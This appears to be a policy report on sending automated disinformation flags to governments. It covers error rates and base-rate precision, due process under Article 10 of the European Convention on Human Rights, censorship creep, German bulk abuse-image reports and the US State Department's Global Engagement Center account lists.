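# Sending Automated Disinformation Flags to Governments: Error Rates, Due Process and Censorship Creep

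## What a flag is, who can receive it, and what censorship creep means

Automated disinformation flagging uses software to scan public posts, adverts and accounts for material that may be false or part of a covert campaign. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. The software raises an alert, and a person or institution decides how to respond. Platforms, universities, private firms and some governments run such systems. In 2026 Spain launched HODIO, which analyses public posts for hate speech and disinformation, according to EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels. Governments want the alerts because foreign states try to mislead voters. Critics object that the officials who receive the alerts are often the people the posts attack.

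A single alert can reach several recipients, as a case from Poland shows. In May 2025, days before the presidential election, the state research institute NASK identified a group of Facebook accounts that were buying political adverts. In one week the accounts had spent more on political content than any registered election committee, according to *Research centre warns of interference in Polish presidential election*, a report by the national news agency PAP. The adverts seemed to back one candidate and discredit the others, and NASK suspected foreign money. It told the Internal Security Agency, asked Facebook's owner, Meta, to deactivate the accounts, and told the public on 14 May.

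At first Meta did not answer. A few hours after the public statement, NASK announced that Meta had blocked the adverts, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland identifies foreign funded political Facebook ads ahead of presidential election* (2025). Meta rejected the suggestion of foreign meddling. The next day Polish journalists tied the adverts to an employee and volunteers of a Polish foundation, Akcja Demokracja. There was no evidence that Rafał Trzaskowski, the candidate the adverts favoured, or his party was involved, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish NGO implicated in alleged illegal election ads favouring frontrunner Trzaskowski* (2025). Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs later told a member of parliament that prosecutors had opened an investigation under Article 299 of the criminal code, which covers money laundering.

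The same alert first got no response, then led to a block, and later reached prosecutors. Meta could also have left the adverts up with a warning label. NASK had suggested that the adverts might be a provocation meant to harm the candidate they appeared to support, but this fit poorly with the reporting about the foundation. The member of parliament asked why the institute had published candidates' names before it had fully verified the case. Every later step could have been the same if software had spotted the accounts.

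### Flags, notices, orders and referrals

A flag is an alert that a post, account or network may break a rule or spread falsehood. It is not itself a decision. A notice, such as NASK's request to Meta, is a flag sent to a platform, which must assess it and may reject it. A referral, such as NASK's to the security agency, is a flag passed to the police, a prosecutor or another state body for possible action against the speaker. An order is a binding demand from an authority to remove content or hand over user data. On paper, a platform that rejects a notice is only disagreeing with the sender, but one that ignores an order risks a penalty.

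Much of what the scanners look for is lawful. In most democracies a person may lawfully post that the government is hiding the true number of deaths in an epidemic, even if the claim is false. Unlawful speech is a narrower category, and it differs between countries. The American law professor Danielle Citron (2018), in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep*, notes that US authorities may punish incitement only where the speaker intends violence and the violence is both likely and imminent, while a number of EU states outlaw hate speech and Holocaust denial. Under their terms of service, platforms may also delete posts that no court could ban. In Poland the adverts contained ordinary campaigning, and any offence would have been in how they were funded, because Polish law bars foreign funding of election campaigns.

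### Who receives a flag, and what they can do with it

| Recipient | What it can do to the speaker | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Label, demote or delete the post; suspend the account, often worldwide | Cannot fine, search or arrest |
| Independent regulator | Put pressure on the platform through fines; in some countries, act against the person who posted | Works under a statute, and courts can review its decisions |
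| Election authority | Publish a correction or complain to the platform; in a few countries, order removal | Usually has no power to punish speakers |
| Police | Question, search, charge | Need a suspected offence, at least in principle |
| Intelligence service | Open a file, watch the speaker, pass the name to other agencies | Rarely has to tell the speaker anything |
| Researchers and the public | Publish the finding, name the account, rebut the claim | Have no coercive power, though a wrong accusation can still do damage |

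Police can charge someone over a single online comment that drew little response, and automated scanning would make such comments easier to find. On 13 May 2020 Mariya Avagyan, who ran a nail salon in the Russian city of Krasnodar, wrote in an Instagram comment that the region had no reported cases of coronavirus, and invited readers to think about why the government would need such a story. She had 2,600 followers. One person liked the comment and another contradicted it. Five days later the police printed it out and charged her with spreading "untrue information", and in June a judge fined her 30,000 roubles, then about €390. These facts come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Avagyan v. Russia* (2025).

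A police file can also do harm without leading to a charge. The European Court of Human Rights, in its guide to the case-law on free expression, describes a 2025 judgment about Russians who tried to stand in municipal elections. The authorities refused to register them based on police information about their opposition activities, which in some cases consisted of expressing political views on social media.

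The direction of a flag also matters. When a state body flags a post to a platform, the risk is to the post, and its author may never learn that an official was involved. Britain's Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit worked this way. Despite its name, it sent what this report calls notices, and Citron reports that it secured the removal of 249,091 items between 2010 and 2015 without formal takedown requests. When a platform flags a post to the state, the risk shifts to the person, because the company can attach a name, phone number or internet address. Third parties, such as charities, universities and monitoring firms, can flag to either side, and their judgement varies a lot. In 2016, twelve organisations reported suspected hate speech to platforms on the European Commission's behalf, and the platforms removed roughly 60% of what some of them reported and 5% of what others did. State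 bodies also flag to one another, as NASK did, in which case no platform is in a position to refuse.

### Why tell a government at all

Some of what a scan finds, such as foreign interference, is plainly government business. A platform can see that accounts act together, but it cannot demand bank records or ask an allied intelligence service who is paying for them. According to Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, researchers who track influence operations reported before the US midterm elections of November 2026 that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing their old tactics. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described videos that misused the names and photographs of real people to smear two Democratic candidates for the Senate. The videos were only "likely" from Russia, and attribution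 often gets no further without a state's help. The people in those videos also had an interest in someone with legal powers hearing about them.

Threats are a second case. Deleting a message that threatens to shoot people at a polling station doesn't make the voters there any safer. It can even make matters worse by removing evidence. Citron, a critic of government flagging, points out that terrorism investigators often depend on traces left on social media.

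The third is the lie about how to vote, such as a wrong date, a polling place that has closed, or a text message saying that people can vote by phone. An election office knows the right answer and can publish it within the hour if someone tells it what is circulating. Brouard and Harper (2026), in *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms*, write that false claims about elections often follow the same pattern every cycle, so officials can prepare much of the correction in advance. Failing to warn officials also does harm. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that cooperation between the US federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the midterms, just as AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce.

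In each of these examples, the recipient can check the facts, such as whether money came from abroad or when the polls close, without ruling on a political argument. The examples make a good case for telling a particular official a particular thing, but a much weaker case for a standing feed of everything that software finds suspicious.

### Censorship creep

Citron calls the danger in such a feed censorship creep, meaning the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals. Engineers and security officials already spoke of "creep" when a tool built for one job was later used for another. Her earlier example of creep was the American fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies first pooled information about terrorism and later covered all crimes and hazards.

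In 2018 she examined Europe's campaign against extremist speech. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, European politicians threatened platforms with fines and criminal liability. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission, promising to review reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove whatever broke their own terms of service. The Commission's first results, published that December, showed that the companies had reviewed 40% of reports within a day and removed 28% of the reported material. Věra Jourová, the commissioner in charge, told them to act quickly if they wanted to convince her that legislation was unnecessary.

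The day before those figures came out, the same four companies announced a shared database of hashes. A hash is a short code that a fixed formula produces from a file, such as a video. The same file always gives the same code, so a platform can spot a copy without anyone watching it. The companies said that each would check a match against its own rules before removing anything. Citron doubted that this would last, because small firms lacked the resources to review every match and large ones might come to trust one another's entries. A video wrongly added to the database would then vanish from most of the internet.

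The first cause she gives is vague definitions. "Inciting hatred" can mean calling a religious group vermin, but an official could stretch it to cover attacks on the Catholic Church for hiding the abuse of children. In her view, the stretching had begun when Jourová criticised the companies under a hate-speech code for failing to remove "fake news". The second cause is global deletion. A French court order blocks a post in France, whereas a company that finds a breach of its terms of service usually deletes the post everywhere, and a 24-hour deadline makes deletion the easiest response. The third cause is opacity, since an official who uses a platform's ordinary complaint form leaves no public record, and the person who posted sees only that the post broke a rule. Reuse underlies all three, because a system built to find and remove one kind of speech can easily be extended to the next.

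Reuse is not automatic, though. Citron's best evidence for this is PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash system for images of child sexual abuse, which had not been used to remove anything else. She credits the clarity of the category and the specialist body that keeps the list. Her wider argument was also partly a forecast, because companies that removed 28% of reported material were not yet deleting whatever officials disliked, even if Europol, the EU police agency, got 91% of what it reported taken down.

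Later evidence from a partisan source gives the forecast some support. *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), by the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee, quotes a handbook on "borderline content" that the EU Internet Forum, the body from which the 2016 code emerged, had issued for tech companies by 2023. Its categories include populist rhetoric, political satire and "anti-EU" content. The committee calls this censorship. The handbook does not prove that anyone deleted a post, and extremists do use jokes as cover. But European officials set up the forum in 2015 to deal with terrorist propaganda and hate speech, and within eight years its guidance also covered satire.

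Citron was writing about extremism, and her article mentions false news mainly as a category to which censorship could spread next. Her argument applies to disinformation with, if anything, more force. Most people can agree on what a beheading video is, but whether a statement is disinformation depends on whether it is false and whether the speaker meant to deceive, and a scanner has only the statement. Facts also change, especially early in a crisis, and many disputed claims are about the government's own actions. Russia shows where this can lead. Its parliament created the offence used against Avagyan in March 2019. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia added offences of spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A 2025 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights covered 161 individual applications from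 people Russia had prosecuted for anti-war statements and activism, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Russia is an extreme case, and censorship there expanded through legislation, without the need for sophisticated software.

### Due process and the Article 10 test

Due process is what an authority owes people when it acts against them. For someone whose post has been flagged, it has five basic elements. The action needs a legal basis, meaning a published rule that the speaker could have read beforehand. Somebody must tell the speaker what has happened, which lawyers call "notice" (a different thing from a notice sent to a platform). The decision needs reasons that address the actual post. The speaker must be able to appeal. Whoever decides should be independent of whoever raised the flag. In a shorter version of her argument, written for the Cato Institute, Citron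 asks platforms for some of the same things when they act on government requests. A flag alone triggers none of these duties, but problems begin when a recipient treats it as a verdict.

In most of Europe the legal yardstick is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people's freedom to hold opinions and to share and receive information and ideas without the state getting in the way. The protection extends to ideas that offend, shock or disturb. A court first asks whether there was an interference at all. A conviction counts, and so, the European Court of Human Rights has held, can a criminal investigation or a prosecutor's written warning. The state must then pass three tests:

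1. The interference was "prescribed by law". The rule must be accessible, and precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of what they say. In one Russian case prosecutors had such unfettered discretion to issue warnings about "extremism" that the law failed here.
2. It pursued a legitimate aim from a closed list, which includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, the protection of health and the rights of others.
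3. It was "necessary in a democratic society". The state has to show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the measure proportionate. Most cases turn on this test.

In Avagyan's case, the Strasbourg court accepted that fighting false information about COVID-19 could in principle be a legitimate aim. Under the Russian provision, the authorities had to show that she knew the claim was untrue, that it was socially important, that she presented it as a reliable report and that it created a specific danger. The Russian courts skipped most of this and faulted her for failing to prove that there was no coronavirus in Krasnodar. No prosecutor took part, so the judge in effect did the prosecutor's job. In April 2025 the Strasbourg court unanimously found violations of Article 10 and of the right to a fair trial.

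Three judges wrote separately that states may act against deliberate campaigns that directly threaten public safety, such as malicious advice about fake cures, but should not serve as "arbiters of 'truth'" in public debate. The majority did not go that far. De Naeyer (2025), in *Avagyan v. Russia*, reads the ruling as leaving room for disinformation laws that target only the most serious cases, if national courts apply them with care.

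Article 10 is weakest against automated flags at the first step, where the applicant must show that there was an interference. The Court does not accept a bare claim that a measure had a "chilling effect"; the applicant has to point to a specific situation in which it did. That is hard for someone who only suspects that an agency has filed her posts, and harder for someone who doesn't know it has. Platforms can sometimes bring the challenge themselves. *Violation of Big Tech's free speech rights by Russia* (McGonagle, 2025) explains that in July 2025 the Court held that Russia had violated Google's own freedom of expression by penalising it for content on its services. But Google knew about the penalties, and Avagyan knew about her fine. Even so, her ruling came almost five years after the police printed out her comment.

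## How often automated flags are wrong

The Krasnodar police charged Mariya Avagyan over one comment that they had printed out. Software that scans a million posts a day could flag tens of thousands of them to the police, and most of those flags could be wrong even if the software is good. Three terms help to explain why. A false positive is a flagged post or account that does not belong to the category sought. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that belong to that category. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to it, so the recipient can use it to judge how far to trust a flag.

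### A worked example

Suppose that software scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are disinformation. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%. If only 0.1% of the posts are disinformation, the same software produces 900 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, and its precision falls below 2%.

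Accuracy, the share of all posts that the software sorts correctly, obscures this. The software here is 95% accurate, but software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

If a human reviewer checks the flags before they are sent, and passes on 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, precision in the 1% case rises sharply to about 62%. More than a third of the flags that reach the recipient are still wrong. The reviewer also has to read 58,500 posts, which takes about 975 hours at a minute each.

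| | 1% of posts are disinformation | 0.1% of posts are disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags from the software | 9,000 | 900 |
| Wrong flags from the software | 49,500 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 15% | 1.8% |
| Right flags after review | 8,100 | 810 |
| Wrong flags after review | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Precision after review | 62% | 14% |

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a paper about datasets that software compiles, gives the general formula:

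precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the base rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of disinformation that the software catches (90% in the example). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags (5%).

Precision depends mostly on the share of posts that are disinformation (π) and the share of innocent posts wrongly flagged (FPR). In the 1% case, catching all disinformation would only raise precision from 15% to 17%. Cutting the FPR from 5% to 0.1% would instead raise it to 90%. A vendor's high catch rate therefore doesn't show that most of its flags are correct.

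A much better detector has the same problem at a lower base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical fraud defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of honest interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and 8.3% when one in a thousand is. To restore precision to about 47% at the lower rate, the defence would have to produce a tenth as many false alarms.

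The 1% and 0.1% figures are not measurements. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of early detection on social media, starts from the earlier finding that misinformation (false content, whether or not it is meant to deceive) makes up only a small fraction of what people read and watch. The share depends on what is scanned, and will be far higher among posts about polling places in the week before an election than among all posts about politics. *Evaluating Deception* recommends limiting checks to the points where a decision matters, because this raises the base rate and therefore precision. It also recommends stating precision for a range of base rates, since people rarely know the true one. For a government, the same software can therefore be useful on a narrow question and close to useless as a general scanner.

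The example also generously assumes that every post clearly is or isn't disinformation, and that the reviewer applies the same standards to all 58,500 posts she reviews.

### From test sets to real posts

Developers often test a detector on a collection in which about half the items are false. On such a collection, the detector in the example would have a precision of 95% instead of 15%, only because the mix of posts is different.

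*FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a tool that sorts texts into six bands by their risk of being viral misinformation. Its developers tested it on 153 texts, and 88% of the 48 in the top band were false. The figures for the six bands imply that about half of all the test texts were false, and that about 8% of the true ones landed in the top band. If the tool did equally well on a feed in which 1% of posts were false, only about 6% of its top-band flags would be right. That estimate rests on a handful of texts, and the tool might do better on everyday posts, which may look less like rumours than the true texts in the test set. It would have to do much better for most of its top-band flags to be right. In the lowest band, which should have been safe, 9% of the test texts were false.

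An agency that receives only the flagged posts can't easily find out how often the flags are wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* points out that nobody can identify the false positives in a collection that a detector has built. Someone has to check a sample of the flagged posts by other means and also look at posts the software didn't flag.

The formula is accurate only if the software's catch rate and false positive rate are the same on real posts as on the test set, and they are often worse. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on fake and genuine video, audio and images that had circulated in 2024. On a standard score where 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means guessing, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, which left many of them close to guessing. Commercial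 detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

Detectors of AI-written text have wrongly flagged some groups of people more often than others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors classed about 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they were nearly perfect on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. The models and detectors have changed since then, but anyone who wants to use such a tool on immigrants' posts should still ask for a test on such posts.

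Software that looks for bots, or automated accounts, has had similar trouble. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser spent three months tracking the scores that Botometer, a widely used tool, gave to 4,134 accounts already known to be human or bot. They found the scores imprecise, especially in German, and so unstable that the same account could be classified as human one week and as a bot another.

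Detectors of coordinated accounts look for groups that post the same things at the same time or share a payment trail. They can correctly identify coordination and still mislead, because trade unions and fan clubs coordinate too. The Polish accounts from the previous section did act together, but the people journalists tied to them worked or volunteered for a Polish foundation.

Most recent work uses large language models as fact-checkers. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested several on claims in many languages that professional fact-checkers had already judged. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, got 62.73% of its verdicts right and declined to judge about 10% of the claims. The strongest, GPT-4o, declined to judge 43%. Declining is often right when the evidence is thin, but a scanner that has to produce a list can rarely do so. All the models made more mistakes on claims that sounded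 factual than on opinions, and results varied between languages. In an earlier test that the study cites, ChatGPT correctly judged 72% of 12,000 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact.

These models are now far behind the best, and a current model that can search the web will make fewer such mistakes. The lower false positive rate makes the worked example less bleak, but even much better models will still face some of the difficulty. When a rumour is an hour old, there may be no reliable report for a model to find. A test on claims that fact-checkers have already picked also leaves out most of what people post, such as jokes, complaints and half-sentences that make no clear claim.

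Language affects the accuracy of automated flags even when it is as widely spoken as German. Garrido Veliz, Schaland and colleagues (2025), in *KI4DEMOKRATIE*, describe a German system for monitoring right-wing discourse online. It relies on translation because its hate-speech and sentiment models work best in English, and the German models they found were often underdeveloped. They tested hate-speech detection on 100 posts from their own data. A specialised model caught 85% of the hate speech with a precision of 0.42, so more than half of its flags were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a general model, reached a precision of 0.53 but caught only 63%. The sample is small, and the system collects posts using a list of 500 keywords, so hate speech is probably more common in its data than on German social media at large. Precision would be lower on an unfiltered feed.

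### Why disinformation is harder to label than an illegal image

Four native speakers had first labelled those 100 German posts by hand, and they often disagreed. Their kappa was about 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A fifth person broke the ties. When people disagree about the right label, a detector's measured error rate depends partly on who did the labelling.

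Those four judged only whether a post's tone was positive, negative or neutral and whether the post was hateful, which they could do by reading it. Reading a post is seldom enough to tell whether it is disinformation. "The polls close at six" is true in Indiana and false in New York, and the post may not mention either state. A post may also repeat a false claim to rebut it, or be a joke that the author's followers understand and a stranger doesn't. The facts may still be in dispute, as they often are early in a crisis.

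Intent is even harder to determine, because the same words can come from a foreign agent or from someone who believes them. A person's posting history or payments may give a clue, but the text alone does not. Calling a text scanner's output "disinformation" therefore accuses the person of deliberate deception when nobody has examined their intent.

Researchers have often avoided the problem by choosing a definition that is easier to automate. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation", notes that many studies count a post as misinformation if it links to a site on a list of unreliable sources. This method misses every falsehood posted without such a link. It also flags true stories on unreliable sites and posts that link to those sites to mock them. The same paper observes that the more believable misinformation is, the harder it must be to detect. Automated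 flags will therefore tend to miss convincing lies more often than clumsy ones.

A fake image is also different from a deception. *Evaluating Deception* describes an applicant with a false identity who resisted in-person verification. A later credentials check exposed the fraud before anyone had run a forensic analysis of the video. Conversely, many AI-generated images are harmless, and a campaign may label them openly.

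### Whether the errors lean to one side

A government that receives flags will want to know whether they fall evenly on its supporters and its opponents. Conservatives in the United States have long complained that platforms punish them more often. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 election and found that Twitter had suspended Trump supporters much more often than Biden supporters. But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality, so a neutral rule could have produced the unequal result. *Friends as Sensors* also found that the quality of the information users shared differed by political orientation, not by how central they were in the network.

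This is good evidence that unequal flagging does not prove bias, but it doesn't show that any particular detector is unbiased. Both studies concern what people shared, and a detector could add its own bias, for instance if it was trained on posts that fact-checkers had chosen mainly from one side. Each party's share of suspensions doesn't show how much of the gap comes from what people shared and how much from the detector. Separating the two requires comparing the false positive rates for each party's supporters, which means someone has to check a random sample of posts from both.

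The choice of what to scan can also introduce bias. KI4DEMOKRATIE monitors right-wing discourse, so it would report nothing from the left even if it made no errors. Its prototype fact-checker sends a post to GPT-3.5 with the author's name, party and the date, searches Google News for the claim, then has the model summarise the first three results and rate the claim from "False" to "True". The model may rate the same sentence differently depending on the speaker's party. A dashboard shows how many claims of each kind each channel has published. Garrido Veliz and colleagues publish figures for hate speech and sentiment but none for the fact-checker, which they call experimental. They also say that they analyse speech, not individuals, and strictly control access. The tally for each channel seems hard to reconcile with the first claim, since the intended users include policymakers.

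### How much human review corrects

The reviewer in the worked example threw out 90% of the wrong flags. If she threw out only half, precision in the 1% case would be about 25% instead of 62%. Precision therefore depends heavily on whether a reviewer judges each post or mostly accepts the machine's flags.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation bias* (Goddard and colleagues, 2012) reviewed studies that were mostly about medicine. In the trials that could be combined, people given wrong advice by a computer were about a quarter more likely to make a wrong decision than people given no advice. Heavy workloads, complicated tasks and time pressure made people more prone to the bias, and a police officer with hundreds of flags to clear before the end of a shift faces all three. Experience with the task made people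 less prone to it.

Something similar happens with AI fact-checks. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not improve participants' overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, participants believed that headline less. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts with time to look things up should do better. But a state body that receives a flag also starts from the machine's verdict, and may know less about the post than an analyst would.

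Careful review takes time, and false claims spread quickly. *Friends as Sensors* cites a simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, based on 10.5 million tweets from around the 2020 US election, in which removing a false claim within 30 minutes cut its total spread by about 94%. A reviewer who takes a day will mostly be too late. This is a good reason to send quick alerts to someone who can publish a correction, such as an election office. It is a much weaker reason to send them to the police, because a prosecution doesn't have to begin that quickly.

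### Machine reports sent to the police in bulk

The best figures on large-scale automated reporting to the police come from a different field. US platforms scan for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that forwards reports concerning Germany to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the government's commissioner for child abuse (UBSKM). Of these, 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 were not.

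The proportion has been stable. In 2023, 89,336 reports were relevant, about half of that year's total, according to a document printed by the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). In June 2026, Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from the United States, and that about half were not criminally relevant.

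The 48% figure is roughly one minus precision, not the scanning software's false positive rate. The match is only rough because the test is whether German law makes the content a crime, and a platform may correctly report a picture that breaks US law or its own rules but is lawful in Germany. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, nevertheless calls the irrelevant half false reports, and says that they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. Her point applies regardless of whose mistake it was, because an officer has still looked at the pictures.

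Relevant reports also often go no further. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that the office had forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can contain several reports, so this doesn't mean that the police dropped nine out of ten. The same article describes BKA staff as already overwhelmed. In September 2026, members of the far-right AfD formally asked the government how many of the 106,353 reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026), in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, also asked whether a person checks every hash match before a prosecution. These are the right questions to ask about any bulk reporting channel, whoever asks them, and a state that opens one should record the answers from the start.

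The BKA also sends automated notices. In May 2025 it told FlokiNET, a hosting company, that one of its servers was distributing images of child abuse, and urgently asked for their removal. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, found that one of the two links in the notice led to footage of the composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other to a song by a Spanish opera singer. Both were ordinary YouTube videos, and the server had been offline for about half a year. FlokiNET says in *Stories from the Secure Uplink* that it replied within two hours and got no answer. The BKA withdrew the notice later that week, after Meister had sent it questions. Apparently nobody had opened the two links to check them. The BKA's press office explained that it automatically collects links from criminal platforms whose data it has seized and passes them to providers for deletion, and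 conceded that some could lead to lawful content.

The BKA also receives reports from hotlines, whose staff check each one for criminal relevance before passing it on. The hotlines sent about 31,000 reports in 2024, compared with 205,728 from NCMEC. Human review outside the police apparently reduces the number of reports, though the hotlines also draw on different sources.

Some of these problems apply directly to disinformation, including the volume of reports and the burden on the recipient, who must sort out everything the sender didn't. Reporting can also continue after the rule that permitted it expires. The EU exemption that let companies voluntarily scan private messages expired on 3 April 2026, and the BKA had warned that reports would drop drastically. But according to Meister, more than 10,000 a month kept coming, because several large companies continued scanning and cited other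 legal grounds.

The 52% does not carry over to disinformation, where the criminally relevant share would almost certainly be much lower. Child abuse images are illegal to possess regardless of who holds them or what they believe, whereas most false statements are lawful. Hash matching can find copies of a known image, but it cannot find a lie that someone has reworded. Missing a report is also more harmful when a child may still be in danger, which can justify police in accepting many useless reports. An officer can usually tell whether an image is illegal by looking at it, but for a disputed claim about a vaccine or a minister, the officer would have to establish the facts and then what the speaker knew, hundreds of times a day.

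## The US State Department: account lists in 2020 and visa holders' posts in 2025

In May 2020 the US State Department gave Twitter a list of about 5,500 accounts that it suspected of boosting Chinese propaganda. Twitter found government bodies, charities and journalists on the list. Five years later the department began reviewing foreign students' posts, reportedly with AI, and immigration authorities detained several people whom officials had singled out for their views on Gaza. Donald Trump was president both times, but in 2025 the department could cancel the speaker's visa rather than only ask a company to act.

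### The Global Engagement Center's lists

The 2020 list came from the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a State Department office that brought several agencies together to counter foreign propaganda. In the U.S. Senate hearing record *S. Hrg. 116–275* (2020), one of the two senators behind the GEC's 2016 founding law said they had wanted an interagency group to help lead this work worldwide. The GEC's remit did not cover American speech. When a reporter asked whether foreign governments were stirring up protests against lockdowns in the United States, the GEC's head, Lea Gabrielle, referred the reporter to domestic agencies.

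At the same event, the State Department's *Briefing With Special Envoy Lea Gabrielle* (2020), Gabrielle explained how the GEC had found the Chinese network. Her analysts examined the recent followers of 36 Twitter accounts belonging to Chinese embassies and foreign ministry officials. Since March, the number of newly created accounts following them had risen from about 30 a day to more than 720. Two foreign ministry accounts shared 3,423 of their latest 10,000 followers, and nearly 40% of the latest followers had joined Twitter within one six-week period. Most of the suspect accounts had been created during Beijing business hours. The GEC concluded that links to the Chinese Communist Party were "highly probable".

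This is decent evidence that somebody was manufacturing followers, but weak evidence about any one account. The covering note sent to Twitter with the list, which the journalist Matt Taibbi published in *Twitter Files*, used a loose test. It said that the accounts showed "inorganic behavior" and followed two or more of the 36 Chinese accounts, and that a good portion of them were new. A foreign correspondent, a trade official or a scholar of China might follow two Chinese embassies. Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore, Manila and Taipei. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic also gave many real people a new reason to read what Chinese officials were posting.

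Twitter disputed the claim on the day of the briefing. Its first review of more than 5,000 accounts found that many belonged to government entities, non-governmental organisations and journalists, and that some had tweeted against Chinese positions, according to CNN's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts*. The department replied that it had sent only a small sample of nearly 250,000 accounts, and that it was not surprising for any sample to include some authentic ones. But its note had described the accounts in that sample as inorganic. Neither side published the share of wrong entries, so the list's precision remains unknown.

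Twitter was blunter in internal emails that Taibbi published in 2023. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, called the list "a total crock", according to Twitter Files' *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* (2023). The list included several Western government accounts and at least three CNN employees based abroad. Taibbi is a fierce critic of the GEC, and he concedes that the third party who searched Twitter's records for him may have left material out. But the emails about the Chinese list match what Twitter told CNN three years earlier.

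The GEC was right that China ran such networks. In June 2020 Twitter removed 23,750 accounts that were spreading Chinese misinformation and about 150,000 more that amplified them, as The New York Times reported in *Twitter Removes Chinese Misinformation Campaign*. Twitter had information about its users that the GEC lacked, which helps explain why it removed so many accounts but rejected the GEC's list.

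For Russia, the GEC relied more on what people posted. In February 2020 it flagged accounts as Russian "personas and proxies" on criteria that included calling the coronavirus an engineered bioweapon, blaming research at the Wuhan institute and attributing the virus to the CIA, according to another instalment of the Twitter Files. It also flagged accounts for retweeting the news that Twitter had banned ZeroHedge, an American website. People with no connection to Russia believed and shared these things too. By May the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, was also claiming that the virus might have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

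The GEC also asked Twitter to review 499 accounts as foreign disinformation, for reasons that included using the messaging app Signal and tweeting the hashtag #IraniansDebateWithBiden. Its reports on Russia counted independent groups that echoed Moscow's themes as part of a propaganda "ecosystem". A Twitter executive summarized this reasoning as "If you retweet a news source linked to Russia, you become Russia-linked".

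Some of the GEC's tips led to bans. Twitter removed @RebelProtests, which the GEC had identified as controlled by Russian military intelligence, and @bricsmedia, which it had linked to the Russian government. Taibbi accepts that some of the GEC's information was good but says most of it was not.

The GEC made its notices harder to refuse by going to the press almost as soon as it told Twitter. One Twitter communications official complained that the short gap between notice and publicity "continues to be problematic". Twitter, Facebook and Google later opposed letting the GEC join their regular calls with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), partly because Roth considered it political and "press-happy". As a compromise, the FBI offered to let the GEC listen but not speak.

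Private groups with GEC funding sent lists too. In June 2021 an analyst at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab gave Twitter about 40,000 accounts that its researchers suspected of working for India's ruling party, as employees or volunteers. Roth checked some of them and replied that virtually all appeared to be real people. The lab's director, Graham Brookie, later said that it had never published the list because it lacked confidence in the findings, though it had sent the list to Twitter, which could suspend the accounts. Brookie also says that the GEC's grants paid only for work with an international focus.

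### Hamilton 68

A private project had already made the same kind of mistake in public. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched Hamilton 68, a website that showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance connected to Russian influence. It kept the accounts' names secret.

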